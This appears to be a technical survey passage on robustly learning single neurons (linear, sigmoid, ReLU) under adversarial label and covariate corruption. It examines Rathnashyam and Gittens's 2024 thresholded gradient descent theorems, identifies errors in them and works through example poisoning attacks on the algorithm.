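ReLU labels have no natural upper limit, so a single false label can make OPT arbitrarily large. Wang and colleagues therefore clip the labels to [−M, M] before training, choosing M based on a bound on ‖w*‖ and the tails of the covariates. After clipping, a fraction ε of false labels adds at most order εM² to the loss at w*.

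### Why the covariates need conditions

Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) showed in *Hardness of Learning a Single Neuron with Adversarial Label Noise* that some restriction on the distribution is probably unavoidable. Under an assumption that Wang and colleagues describe as cryptographic, no polynomial-time algorithm can come within any constant factor of OPT on every distribution for several activations, including the ReLU and the sigmoid. This holds even if the algorithm may return a function that is not a neuron. The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can refute random XOR formulas, which means certifying that no assignment of true and false satisfies nearly all of a large set of random parity constraints. A second proof covers statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages.

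When covariates and weights have length at most 1, Frei and colleagues prove a factor of 164 for the sigmoid on every distribution. The hard distributions must therefore involve longer covariates or weights, which put inputs on the flat parts of the curve.

Gaussian covariates do not guarantee efficient learning if the activation can fall as well as rise. According to *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021), an efficient algorithm that predicts a cosine neuron even slightly better than a trivial guess would also solve an approximate shortest-vector problem on lattices, which cryptographers commonly assume is hard. The result assumes a small adversarial error in each label, and without that error the neuron is no longer hard to learn.

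A constant-factor guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) considers labels that give the parity of a fixed set of input bits. A ReLU neuron can correlate noticeably with such labels, but gradient descent with added noise lowers the squared loss only exponentially little below 1, the loss from always predicting zero. When the set of bits is large, OPT is close to 1, so always predicting zero already satisfies a guarantee with C = 2.

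*Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* (2025) extended the constant-factor guarantee, with Gaussian covariates, to known non-decreasing activations whose outputs have slightly more than two finite moments. A bound on the second moment alone is not enough. Suppose an activation is 0 below z = 5 and 1,870 above it, and ‖w*‖ = 1. The mean squared output is about 1, but only one example in 3.5 million has a nonzero label. If the threshold rises, and the output above it grows to keep the mean square near 1, nonzero labels become too rare for any fixed sample size to be enough.

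*Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (2025) handles activations unknown to the learner, with no limit on their slope. For non-Gaussian covariates, a constant-factor guarantee remained open even for a known ReLU with an arbitrary threshold. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) instead fits a polynomial to data from sigmoid and other networks. The polynomial can predict labels well but does not estimate w*.

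### When the distribution shifts

Li, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise*, allow the distribution of the examples to change as well as the labels. The learner trains on one distribution and has to do well on the worst distribution near it, with a penalty on the χ² divergence, the mean squared relative change in density. The algorithm alternates between reweighting the examples to raise the loss and updating the weight vector to lower it. For convex activations such as the ReLU and leaky ReLU, it returns ŵ with

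‖ŵ − w*‖² ≤ C · OPT + τ,

where w* minimises the penalised worst-case loss and OPT is the loss of w* on the corresponding worst distribution. That distribution must satisfy margin and tail conditions like those of Wang and colleagues. The sample has order d/τ² up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm does not protect against planted training examples, even though the clean distribution can be close to the contaminated one in χ² divergence. Deleting 5% of a distribution and rescaling the rest gives a divergence of only 0.053. The algorithm trains against the distribution with the largest penalised loss, so it gives more weight to badly fitted examples, whereas trimming removes them.

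### Exact recovery from a stream

If the clean labels have no noise and the adversary cannot choose which labels to corrupt, the learner can recover w* to any accuracy. Jeong, Needell and Rebrova (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent for Streaming Linear and Rectified Linear Systems*, study examples that arrive one at a time and cannot be stored. For each example, with probability p and independently of everything else, the adversary may replace the label with any value after seeing the example. This is called Massart noise, and it is weaker than label corruption, where the adversary chooses which labels to change.

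Their method, SGD-exp, minimises the absolute error instead of the squared error. For a linear neuron, step k is

w ← w + Gλ⁻ᵏ · sign(y − w·x) · x,

with λ slightly above 1 and covariates of length 1. Only the sign of the residual matters, so a label of −998 moves the weights no further than a label of −1.9 with the same sign of residual. Clean examples pull w towards w* and corrupted ones can at worst pull equally hard the other way, which leaves a net pull proportional to 1 − 2p. The shrinking step size then lets the error fall almost geometrically. This works for every p below one half, and no method can tolerate more.

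The guaranteed rate is much slower than the one Jeong and colleagues saw in simulations. With d = 100 and p = 0.4, the theorem guarantees that about 31 billion examples are enough to reduce the error to a thousandth of ‖w*‖ with probability 95%. In simulations with the same d and p, the error converged geometrically with a step size that fell a thousandfold every 230,000 examples. The learner also has to fix the number of steps in advance and know an upper bound on ‖w*‖.

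The theorem for ReLU neurons has the same form and requires symmetry conditions on the covariates, which Gaussian directions satisfy. The theorem's condition on the step size implies that w starts at 0, but the update as printed changes w only when w·x > 0, so w never changes. Setting the ReLU's derivative at zero to 1 fixes this.

Conditions on the covariates matter here too. In *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2022) proved that with arbitrary covariates, statistical query algorithms need super-polynomial resources to reach a small squared loss for ReLU and several other activations. Jeong and colleagues leave open how much corruption a streaming method can tolerate when the adversary picks which labels to change.

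### Small changes to many labels

Karmakar, Mukherjee and Muthukumar (2020), in *Guarantees on Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks Under a Data Poisoning Attack*, instead limit how much the adversary can change each label. The adversary attacks each label with probability β and can shift it by up to θ in either direction. The learner omits the slope factor from its update, as Wang and colleagues later did. Without an attack, it recovers w* to any accuracy. Under attack, the theorem guarantees an error of at most θ/√(δc) with probability 1 − δ, where c must be positive.

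The formula for c limits the fraction of labels the adversary can attack, although their paper presents the defence as allowing any fraction, even all of them. For a ReLU neuron and Gaussian covariates with standard deviation s in every direction, c is about s/(β√d) − 1. With s = 1 and d = 100, the theorem therefore applies only if β is below about 10%. At β = 5%, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the error bound is 0.45.

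The identity used above to show sharpness gives a better bound when data are unlimited. With s = 1, the clean labels pull w towards w* with strength ½‖Δ‖², while the attack can push back with at most βθ · E|Δ·x| = 0.80βθ‖Δ‖. The update therefore reduces the error to at most 1.6βθ, for any β and in any dimension, which is 0.008 at β = 5% and θ = 0.1. An adversary that can choose which labels to attack does best to pick those with the largest |Δ·x|, which raises the bound at ε = 0.01 from 0.016θ to 0.058θ. For bounded changes to the labels of a Gaussian ReLU neuron, the error bound is thus nearly proportional to ε, whereas the bound derived through OPT scales only as √ε.

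## Covariance eigenvalues and thresholded gradient descent on a linear neuron, 2024

Awasthi and colleagues proved a near-optimal guarantee for trimming in 2022, but it requires full refits. For gradient steps, which take less computation, the theorem of Bhatia and colleagues covers only nearly spherical covariates, and Shen and Sanghavi's theorem leaves an error of order ν.

In September 2024, Rathnashyam and Gittens posted a theorem on gradient descent that allows any κ, corrupted covariates and noisy labels. The error shrinks almost in proportion to ε. The theorem requires ε to be small compared with 1/κ and the corrupted covariates to have bounded length. They present it as a warm-up for nonlinear activations.

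### The theorem

The algorithm is the trimming loop with one gradient step per round, started at w = 0. Theorem 7 assumes strong contamination, Gaussian label noise, sub-Gaussian clean covariates with second-moment matrix Σ, and corrupted covariates whose squared length is at most B. After order κ log(‖w*‖/τ) rounds, the estimation error is at most

τ + C · νε√(B log(1/ε))/λmin.

The proof gives C = 186, but summing its last recursion correctly gives a value of up to 263. The theorem also covers several linear neurons that share the same covariates. In that case, trimming uses each example's total loss, and the bound grows with the square root of the number of neurons.

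The printed theorem is wrong because it omits the factor 1/λmin, which appears only in the proof. Its bound falls when all the covariates shrink, although the error in the weights grows. The printed bound for robust gradient descent has the same flaw.

Rathnashyam and Gittens also give three different step sizes: 0.1κ in the algorithm, 0.1/λmax² in the theorem and 0.1/λmax in the proof. Only the proof's step size works for covariates of every scale. If Σ = 0.01·I, the theorem's step size is 1,000, and each step on clean data multiplies the error by −19. The algorithm's step size has the same effect when λmax = 1 and κ = 100. The number of rounds is of order κ² in the algorithm but κ in the theorem, which matches the proof.

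### A pull from clean examples and a push from corrupted ones

The proof follows the error w − w* through one step and separates the examples into kept clean, kept corrupted and discarded clean ones. Three numbers describe their covariates:

- a is the smallest value of Σ(v·x)²/N over the kept clean examples, for any unit vector v.
- p² is the largest value of the same sum over the kept corrupted examples.
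- q² is its largest value over the discarded clean examples.

Up to the factor √N, p and q are the spectral norms of the two groups' covariate matrices.

Without noise, the kept clean examples act as in ordinary gradient descent and pull the weights towards w* with strength at least a times the current error. The kept corrupted examples contribute a sum of residuals times covariates. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of this sum is at most N · p times the root mean square residual, with the mean taken over all N examples. The trimming inequality allows the proof to replace the corrupted residuals with those of the discarded clean examples, which are at most q times the current error. Together,

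new error ≤ (1 − 2η(a − pq)/(1−ε)) · old error + noise terms.

(The 2 appears because Rathnashyam and Gittens leave out the half in the squared loss.) The error shrinks if pq is smaller than a.

The corrupted covariates affect this push only through p, whereas in an untrimmed gradient their length counts twice, once in the covariate and once in the residual. Long planted covariates therefore cannot make the iteration diverge. If a step overshoots because of them, their residuals become large and the next round of trimming discards them.

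Noise in the kept clean labels adds another term. Rathnashyam and Gittens write it as the noise from all the remaining clean examples minus the noise from the discarded ones. The first part averages out as N grows, and the second involves at most εN examples, so the final error can be nearly proportional to ε.

Their bound on these two parts has a gap. It relies on a lemma for fixed covariates and independent noise, but the adversary chooses which clean examples remain after seeing their noise, and trimming then discards those with large residuals. For any direction v, an adversary can remove the εN examples with the largest ξ(v·x). The remaining noise then no longer averages out, however large the sample. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality repairs the argument at the cost of an additional error of order

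νε log(1/ε)√λmax/λmin.

This affects the rate only when B is below λmax log(1/ε). Suppose that Σ = I, ν = 1, ε = 0.005 and every planted covariate has length 0.001, so B is one millionth. The theorem's bound is 0.002, even with C = 186. Yet an adversary can replace clean examples with uninformative ones of that length until two different neurons produce the same data. By the two-point argument behind the lower bounds, no method can then guarantee an error below 0.008.

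### What remains after deleting clean examples

The kept clean examples must still cover every direction. Lemma 21 of Rathnashyam and Gittens guarantees this for all possible deletions at once. For a sample of order d/ε, with high probability:

- any εN clean examples have q² ≤ 10λmax ε log(1/ε),
- after the removal of any εN clean examples, the rest have a ≥ λmin/4.

Bhatia and colleagues had introduced both properties in 2015 under the names subset strong smoothness and subset strong convexity.

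The first bound comes from applying a standard estimate to one subset and adding up the failure probabilities over all subsets of that size. The second follows by subtraction. With enough data, the full sample has smallest eigenvalue at least ¾λmin, and deleting examples lowers it by at most the largest eigenvalue of the deleted part. Hence

a ≥ ¾λmin − 10λmax ε log(1/ε).

The right side is at least λmin/4 only if ε log(1/ε) ≤ 1/(20κ). The lemma assumes only that ε ≤ 1/(30κ), which is not enough. For example, at κ = 1 and ε = 1/30, the right side is −0.38λmin.

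The theorem needs an even lower limit, because the adversary can replace εN clean examples and trimming can discard another εN. The proof therefore halves the limit to 1/(60κ), and the corrected limit halves as well. The table shows how strict these limits are.

| κ | Lemma as stated | Lemma as its proof supports it | Corrected limit for the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.56% |
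| 10 | 0.33% | 0.07% | 0.034% |
| 100 | 0.033% | 0.005% | 0.0025% |

At κ = 100, a dataset of 10,000 examples could not contain even one corrupted example.

For Gaussian covariates, the lemma's conclusion holds far more widely than its proof shows. Multiplying the covariates by Σ^(−1/2) reduces the problem to the case Σ = I, so the share of the second moment that remains in each direction depends only on ε. Direct calculation for a large sample shows that this share stays above a quarter until the adversary deletes about 27% of the examples, whatever κ is. The subtraction in the proof gives a loose bound because it compares the weakest direction of the full sample with the strongest direction of the deleted part.

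Some limit of order 1/κ is unavoidable, however, if the sub-Gaussian assumption bounds only the largest eigenvalue of the proxy Γ, because the rare-coordinate attack of Bakshi and Prasad then applies. For example, if one coordinate of x is ±1 in 1% of examples and 0 in the rest, every other coordinate is always ±1, and all signs are independent, then κ is 100 and replacing 1% of the examples is enough to hide the weight on that coordinate. The covariates in this example are bounded, but the rare coordinate has a heavy tail relative to its small variance.

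### The number of steps

Suppose that pq is at most λmin/8, so that the corrupted examples cancel at most half of the guaranteed clean pull of λmin/4. With step size 0.1/λmax, each step then multiplies the error by about

1 − 1/(40κ),

apart from the noise terms. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes 273 steps at κ = 1, about 2,760 at κ = 10 and about 27,600 at κ = 100.

On clean data with κ = 1, gradient descent can finish in a single step. The factor of 40 arises because the proof uses a step one fifth the size of the largest that avoids overshooting, and guarantees only that at least an eighth of the clean pull remains after deletion and corruption. The written proof also loses a factor of 2 when it takes a square root, which the argument above avoids by working directly with the eigenvalues of the kept clean examples.

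Thresholded gradient descent is much faster than trimmed maximum likelihood, judging by the proved bounds. For one neuron with d = 100, a refit takes about as much computation as 100 gradient steps, so 273κ gradient steps take about as much as 2.7κ refits. The bound of Awasthi and colleagues for trimmed maximum likelihood, with constants set to 1, allows up to 40,000 refits at ε = 0.005 and ν = 1.

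That bound is pessimistic, though, and gradient steps compare less favorably with TORRENT, the 2015 trimming algorithm. For noiseless labels, Gaussian covariates and 1% label corruption, each of TORRENT's full refits removes at least 81% of the error. Five refits therefore reduce the error at least a thousandfold at every κ, and they take as much computation as 500 gradient steps. Gradient steps are guaranteed to achieve the same reduction with less computation only when κ is below about 2.

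Bhatia and colleagues compared the two kinds of update on covariates whose variances were drawn uniformly between 0 and 5. Their hybrid of the two converged much faster than either alone.

Rathnashyam and Gittens state a running time in the abstract for their own algorithm as well that is shorter than the time needed to read the data. In the introduction, they instead state a running time polynomial in N and d. For a single neuron, the proof supports a running time of order Ndκ log(‖w*‖/τ).

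### How long the corrupted covariates may be

B enters the proof through the bound p² ≤ εB. Requiring pq to be at most λmin/8 gives a second limit on ε:

ε√log(1/ε) ≤ λmin/√(640Bλmax).

The proof has a similar condition but omits the logarithm.

A learner can enforce some bound B by discarding every example whose covariate is longer than clean covariates normally are. With Gaussian covariates and Σ = I, clean covariates have squared length close to d, so B cannot be much below d without discarding most of the clean data. Setting B = d makes both the error and the tolerated corruption depend on the dimension. The error bound becomes order

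νε√(d log(1/ε)),

while the largest tolerated ε shrinks roughly as 1/√d. By the second limit, that is 0.16% at d = 100 and 0.013% at d = 10,000. Even there, the guarantee is weak. With C = 186, the error bound at the largest ε that this limit allows is about 7ν for every B, so a learner who always returns zero does as well whenever ‖w*‖ is below 7ν.

Better constants would not remove the dependence on d. Rathnashyam and Gittens's theorem therefore does not imply the constant breakdown point they claim. Its tolerance for corruption also falls as 1/√d when corrupted covariates are as long as clean ones. Bhatia and colleagues had criticised a 2013 method by Yudong Chen, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor for this scaling. That method has an error of order ε√d, and they said it tolerates a vanishing fraction of corruptions.

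An attack on the algorithm with d = 100, Σ = I and noiseless labels demonstrates the problem. The adversary replaces 4% of the examples with x = 10u, y = 0, where u is the unit vector in the direction of w*. These covariates have the same length as typical clean ones. At w = 0 the planted examples have zero residual, so the algorithm keeps them. The kept clean examples pull w towards w*, the planted ones pull it back towards zero, and for a large sample the weights settle at 0.15w*.

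At that point each planted example has a residual of 1.53‖w*‖. The 4% of examples with the largest residuals are all clean, with residuals above 1.72‖w*‖, so trimming never removes a planted example. The final error is 0.85‖w*‖. The adversary can do this for every w*, so the error grows without limit as ‖w*‖ grows.

In this attack, the planted fraction needed to trap the weights falls as the permitted covariate length grows. With d = 10,000 and planted covariates of length 100, a fraction of 0.35% is enough if the step size is 0.01. At the proof's step size of 0.1, the first step moves w to about 0.19w*, where the planted residuals are so large that trimming discards all the planted examples. If the adversary instead plants 4% of the examples, with covariates of length 10, the attack works at this step size in every dimension. The algorithm's breakdown point under strong contamination is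 therefore at most 4% when Σ = I and the step size is 0.1, and with smaller steps it can fall as d grows.

### Corrupted covariates that spread out

The bound p² ≤ εB is tight only when all the corrupted covariates point in the same direction, as they do in the attack. If they spread out as clean covariates do, p can be much smaller. The second bound in Corollary 8 of Rathnashyam and Gittens therefore assumes that the corrupted covariates are sub-Gaussian too. Lemma 21 then gives p² ≤ 10λmax ε log(1/ε), and for Σ = I the error becomes order

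νε log(1/ε),

with no factor of d. The abstract states this error for the linear neuron without mentioning the assumption. At ε = 0.001 and ν = 1, it is 0.007 with hidden constants set to 1.

The tolerated fraction no longer depends on d either. The condition pq ≤ λmin/8 becomes ε log(1/ε) ≤ 1/(80κ), which allows 0.2% corruption at κ = 1 and 0.014% at κ = 10. The claim of a constant breakdown point is therefore correct in this setting for any fixed κ. The assumption holds under label corruption because the corrupted examples keep their clean covariates, and the lemma applies to every subset of clean covariates. It also allows edited covariates that resemble clean ones, but not leverage points.

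Rathnashyam and Gittens write that their method can handle corrupted covariates directly and needs only the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, whereas Awasthi and colleagues have to filter the covariates first. To get an error of order νε log(1/ε), the corollary uses an assumption instead of a filter. When Σ is known, filtering first could make this assumption unnecessary, since a filter limits p² to order ε log(1/ε) after rescaling the covariates to Σ = I. Gradient steps on the filtered data should then achieve the error of Awasthi and colleagues under strong contamination in logarithmically many rounds, although neither paper proves this.

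The corollary's sample size of order d/ε is too small for its error bound. Even without an adversary, no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than ν√(d/N), which is ν√ε at this sample size. At ε = 0.0001 and ν = 1, ν√ε is 0.01, while the corollary's bound is 0.0009. The ratio between them grows as ε shrinks, so no choice of constants can fix the problem. The theorem's sample size of order d/ε², the same as in Awasthi and colleagues, is large enough.

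For a general Σ, the same argument bounds the error by order νε log(1/ε)√λmax/λmin. The unavoidable error is of order νε/√λmin, so apart from the logarithm, the bound is too large by a factor of √κ. For Gaussian covariates and label corruption, this factor comes from the proof, which measures the plain distance ‖w − w*‖ at every step.

Measuring the error as r = ‖Σ^(1/2)(w − w*)‖ removes the dependence on κ. With a small enough step size, each gradient step lowers the loss on the kept examples, and trimming again cannot raise it, so the gradient on the kept examples tends to zero. Where this gradient vanishes, the contributions from clean and corrupted examples cancel. After rescaling to Σ = I, the clean contribution is at least a · r, and the corrupted contribution is at most pq · r plus noise of order νε log(1/ε). None of these rescaled quantities depends on κ.

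As long as a exceeds pq by a fixed margin, r is therefore at most of order νε log(1/ε), and the plain error is at most of order νε log(1/ε)/√λmin. For a large Gaussian sample, direct calculation shows that a exceeds pq for every ε up to about 8%, regardless of κ. In this setting, a large κ slows the algorithm but doesn't change the fraction of false labels it can tolerate.

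## Thresholded gradient descent on sigmoid and ReLU neurons, 2024

Rathnashyam and Gittens prove the linear theorem as a preliminary to their main results, which concern nonlinear activations. The algorithm is still the trimming loop with one gradient step per round, and the adversary can again change both covariates and labels. Rathnashyam and Gittens believe these are the first guarantees for iterative thresholding under strong contamination that go beyond generalized linear models. The paper reports no experiments.

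The table gives their three theorems as printed, without hidden constants. L and γ are the largest and smallest slopes of the activation, B bounds the squared length of corrupted covariates, and ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the sub-Gaussian proxy.

| | Sigmoid (Theorem 12) | Leaky ReLU (Theorem 13) | ReLU (Theorem 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean covariates | bounded, sub-Gaussian | sub-Gaussian | sub-Gaussian, hypercontractive |
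| Sample size | d/ε² | not stated | d/ε |
| Largest ε | not stated | γ²λmin/√(32Bλmax) | not stated |
| Steps | κ log(‖w*‖/τ) | γ⁻²κ log(‖w*‖/τ) | κ log(‖w*‖/τ) |
| Main error term | (L/γ)²κν√(ε log(1/ε)) | (‖Γ‖/λmin)ν√(ε log(1/ε)) | (‖Γ‖/λmin)ν√(ε log(1/ε)) |
| Other error term | (L/γ)²ε√(B log(1/ε))/λmin | γ⁻²κνε√(B log(1/ε)) | κνε√(B log(1/ε)) |

These error terms need correcting. Multiplying the activation and the noise by ten makes all labels ten times larger and leaves the weights unchanged, yet the main sigmoid term also grows tenfold. Shrinking every covariate to a tenth of its size makes the weights and any error in them ten times larger, but none of the three main terms changes. The other sigmoid term is missing the factor ν, which is in the proof until its last few lines. The main leaky ReLU term is missing the factor γ⁻² that appears in the paper's summary table.

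For sigmoid and leaky ReLU neurons, the steps of the proofs support an error of order

νL(√(λmax ε log(1/ε)) + ε√(B log(1/ε)))/(γ²λmin),

if ‖Γ‖ is of order λmax. This vanishes when the labels have no noise, whereas the printed sigmoid bound stays positive.

The abstract and Theorem 12 also give different sample sizes, d/ε and d/ε² respectively. For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, these are 10,000 and one million examples. The proof of Theorem 12 uses d/ε, up to logarithmic factors. That is enough for an error of order √ε, because with N = d/ε examples the ordinary sampling error is about ν√(d/N) = ν√ε.

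No corrected version seems to have appeared. The preprint's record lists only the version that Rathnashyam and Gittens submitted on 5 September 2024, and it gives no journal reference.

### Slopes in place of convexity

The squared loss of a sigmoid neuron cannot be convex, because on any dataset it is bounded without being constant. The proof therefore checks only that the gradient on clean examples points away from w*, so that a step against it moves closer. For a clean example without noise, let z = w·x and z* = w*·x. It contributes

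(σ(z) − σ(z*)) · σ′(z) · (z − z*)

to the inner product of the gradient and w − w*. Since σ is increasing, the first and last factors have the same sign, and the contribution is at least γ²(z − z*)². Averaged over the kept clean examples, the pull towards w* is at least γ²a times the current error, where a is their smallest second moment in any direction. For a linear neuron it was a.

The corrupted examples enter almost as before. Each has a gradient no longer than L times its residual times the length of its covariate. The trimming inequality then replaces the corrupted residuals with those of discarded clean examples, and these are at most L|z − z*| plus noise. With p² and q² the largest second moments of the kept corrupted and discarded clean covariates, a small enough step gives

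new error ≤ (1 − 2η(γ²a − L²pq)/(1−ε)) · old error + noise terms.

The error shrinks only if L²pq is below γ²a, which is stricter than the linear condition by a factor of (L/γ)².

The proof turns this into a limit on ε, but the printed condition has ε² where the preceding lines justify only ε. If d = 100, Σ = I, B = 100 and all inputs to a logistic sigmoid lie between −2 and 2, the printed condition allows 13% corruption, while the preceding lines justify only about 0.004%.

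The step count in Theorem 12 also omits a factor. By the mean value theorem, the clean part of the gradient equals a symmetric matrix times w − w*, and the eigenvalues of that matrix lie between γ²a and order L²λmax. A step size of order 1/(L²λmax) is therefore safe, and the number of steps is of order (L/γ)²κ log(‖w*‖/τ). The written proof does not use this eigenvalue bound and takes a much smaller step, which squares the factor (L/γ)²κ. For a sigmoid with inputs between −5 and 5 and κ = 1, the factor is 1,400 with the larger step and two million with the smaller one, but Theorem 12 gives it as 1.

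### The cost of flat tails

A sigmoid's slope is smallest at the most extreme input that occurs, so the guarantee weakens very quickly as the range of inputs widens. The error column in this table uses the corrected main term with ε = 0.01, ν = 0.1, Σ = I and hidden constants set to 1.

| Inputs between | γ | γ⁻² | (L/γ)² | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0.105 | 91 | 5.7 | 0.49 |
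| −5 and 5 | 0.0066 | 23,000 | 1,400 | 120 |
| −10 and 10 | 0.000045 | 5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁷ | 2.6 million |

The theorem needs bounded clean covariates, because with unbounded covariates γ would be zero and the bound infinite. Rathnashyam and Gittens list this condition in their summary table but not in the theorem's statement.

However, the bound on the covariates does not keep the inputs small. The proof allows w to be twice as long as R, the known limit on ‖w*‖, so inputs can reach 2R√B. (The proof has 2RB because B is a length there and a squared length elsewhere.) When d = 100 and Σ = I, the average squared length of the covariates is 100, so B is at least 100. The inputs are then guaranteed to stay between −2 and 2 only if R is at most 0.1. In that case, a learner that always returns zero has an error of at most 0.1, well below the 0.49 in the table.

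Most of this penalty comes from the proof, which uses the slope at the most extreme input for every example, although gradient descent responds to an average over examples. For Gaussian covariates with Σ = I and ‖w*‖ = 1, direct calculation shows that the expected loss at w* has curvature 0.024 in the direction of w* and 0.045 in every perpendicular direction, for any d. With d = 100, however, the proof has to allow for inputs up to 20, where γ² is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

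A leaky ReLU has no flat tails, so Theorem 13 needs no bound on the clean covariates. With slope 0.1 for negative inputs, γ⁻² is 100 whatever the covariates' norms. The corrected main term is still 21ν at ε = 0.01 and Σ = I. The limit on ε is also strict. With B = 100 it is 0.018%, which allows at most one corrupted example in a sample of 10,000.

The proof of Theorem 13 wrongly treats the squared loss of a leaky ReLU as convex. For a single example with x = 1 and y = 2, the derivative of the loss falls from −0.2 to −2 as w passes zero from below, but the derivative of a convex function never decreases. The error comes from integrating a second derivative that ignores this jump. The slope argument used for the sigmoid fixes the proof because it doesn't need a second derivative.

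If the covariates are symmetric, the factor of 100 is also far too large. The activation then has slope 1 on half of the inputs, so the curvature at w* is ½(1 + γ²), about 0.5 for Σ = I, compared with 0.01 in the worst case.

### ReLU neurons and the angle between w and w*

For a ReLU, γ is zero, and an example with w·x < 0 contributes nothing to the gradient. Among the remaining examples, those with w*·x > 0 behave as they would for a linear neuron. Those with w*·x ≤ 0 also pull w toward w*, but the proof does not count their contribution. The guaranteed pull therefore comes from the examples active under both w and w*, and its size depends on the angle Θ between the two vectors.

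For Gaussian covariates with Σ = I, the smallest second moment of these examples in any direction is

(π − Θ − sin Θ)/(2π).

This is 0.5 when the vectors are aligned, 0.20 at 60°, 0.09 at 90° and 0.03 at 120°. It is zero when they point in opposite directions, because no example is then active under both. The corresponding lemma of Rathnashyam and Gittens gives a value π times larger, a mistake that affects only constants. At Θ = 0 their value is about 1.57, which is impossible because dropping examples cannot raise a second moment above its original value of 1.

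A more serious problem is that the lemma assumes Σ = I and a distribution that is the same in every direction. The proof of Theorem 15 therefore covers only κ = 1, although the theorem states a bound for every κ. The hypercontractivity condition is also flawed. It requires the average of ‖x‖⁴ to be at most a constant times the average of ‖x‖². For Gaussian covariates with Σ = I, these averages are d² + 2d and d, so the constant must be at least d + 2, which grows with the dimension.

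To keep Θ below 90°, the proof needs a starting point closer to w* than zero is. The learner draws it uniformly from a ball around zero with radius α‖w*‖, which requires some idea of ‖w*‖. A lemma that they take from a 2018 paper by Simon Du and co-authors says that if α is at most 1/√(2πd), the start lies within √(1 − α²)‖w*‖ of w* with probability at least

½ − α√(πd/2).

The probability of a successful start is zero at the largest permitted α and one quarter at half that value. For d = 100, half the largest value is α = 0.02, so a successful start is only 0.02% closer to w* than the zero vector is. The success probability in Theorem 15 does not include the risk of an unsuccessful start.

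Rathnashyam and Gittens suggest restarting several times and using clean test data to decide when to stop. If each start succeeds with probability one quarter, the chance that 17 starts all fail is below 1%. The test data must be clean because an adversary could otherwise make a bad candidate look best. For Gaussian covariates with Σ = I, a candidate at distance r from w* has an expected squared error of at least ν² + r²/4, so a poor run can be identified with a large enough clean test set. Comparing a few candidates need not take more clean examples as d grows, whereas training on clean data alone does.

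The coin flip may be unnecessary. With Gaussian covariates and a very short w, a gradient step on clean data moves w in the direction

(π − Θ) · w*/‖w*‖ + sin Θ · w/‖w‖.

This has a positive component along w* at every angle below 180°. In 100 dimensions, a random start is typically within about 6° of perpendicular to w*, and a start at 91° does nearly as well as one at 89°. Setting the ReLU's slope at zero to 1 makes a random start unnecessary, because the first clean step from w = 0 points directly at w*.

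None of this protects the ReLU from leverage points. Suppose d = 100, Σ = I, the labels are noiseless, and training starts at w = 0 with that convention. The adversary replaces 2% of the examples with x = 10u, y = 0, where u is the unit vector in the direction of w*. For a large sample, the weights settle at 0.16w*. At that point the planted examples have residual 1.57‖w*‖, while the 2% of examples with the largest residuals are all clean and have residuals above 1.72‖w*‖. Trimming never removes a planted example, and the final error is 0.84‖w*‖. The same attack at 2% fails on a linear neuron because all the clean examples contribute to the gradient, whereas only half do for the ReLU.

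### Where the square root comes from

For the linear neuron, the error under label corruption is almost proportional to ε, but for all three nonlinear activations it grows as √(ε log(1/ε)). The difference comes from how the proofs bound the noise ξ in the kept clean labels, which adds the sum of ξσ′(w·x)x to the gradient. The linear proof splits this sum into the noise on all clean examples minus the noise on the discarded ones, and in a large sample the first term becomes negligible. The sigmoid proof bounds the whole sum directly.

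The proof first fixes a kept set, a weight vector w and a direction v. The average of ξσ′(w·x)(v·x) is then very likely to be within a few multiples of νL√(λmax/N) of zero. But the adversary and the trimming step choose the kept set after seeing the noise, so the bound has to hold for every possible set at once. With N = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the proof allows for about e⁵⁶⁰ sets. If the average is Gaussian, a bound likely to hold for all of them needs a margin of about 33 standard deviations, which is 0.33ν when Σ = I and the slope is 1. More data doesn't shrink this margin, because the number of sets grows exponentially with N.

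This treats the kept sets as unrelated, although any two of them share at least 98% of their examples. Subtracting the removed examples' contribution from the full-sample total makes use of that overlap. For a linear neuron with Gaussian covariates and a large sample, direct calculation shows that removing the most harmful 1% of examples shifts the average noise in any direction by only 0.04ν. For a logistic sigmoid, the shift is at most 0.01ν because the slope never exceeds one quarter.

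Rathnashyam and Gittens explain the gap by saying that the linear proof can use the consistency of least squares, whose estimate approaches w* as clean data accumulate. Their sigmoid proof has no equivalent property to use, but the subtraction requires only that the average of ξσ′(w·x)x over all N original clean examples be close to zero for every w that gradient descent might visit. The expected value is exactly zero at each w because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the covariates. A covering argument like the one in their proof, but without the union over kept sets, should bound the deviation for all w at once by order νL√(dλmax/N), up to logarithmic factors.

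The examples missing from the kept set number at most 2εN: those that the adversary replaced and those that trimming discarded. Thin tails limit their noise to order νL√λmax · ε log(1/ε). The final error would then be of order

νL(√λmax · ε log(1/ε) + ε√(B log(1/ε)))/(γ²λmin).

At ε = 0.0001, this replaces a factor of 0.030 in the main term with 0.0009. The argument is a sketch, not a published theorem. It needs noise with thin tails and a sample of order d/ε², which is the size Theorem 12 states. It should also work for ReLU neurons, since their slopes are bounded too. The slope factors would remain, so for a sigmoid with Σ = I, the bound would still exceed the unavoidable error of order νε/L by a factor of about (L/γ)², ignoring logarithms.

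Other work leaves the question partly open. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) asks whether any estimator for generalized linear models under Huber contamination can have an error below order √ε, and reports that no lower bounds are known for such models in general. Das and colleagues state that the trimmed maximum likelihood estimator of Awasthi and colleagues has an error of order νε log(1/ε) for monotone activations under Gaussian noise. This overstates the result, which in the Gaussian case assumes that the mean label is w·x itself. Neither that result nor the one for logistic regression, which has binary labels, covers a sigmoid with Gaussian noise.

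### When the learner does not know ε

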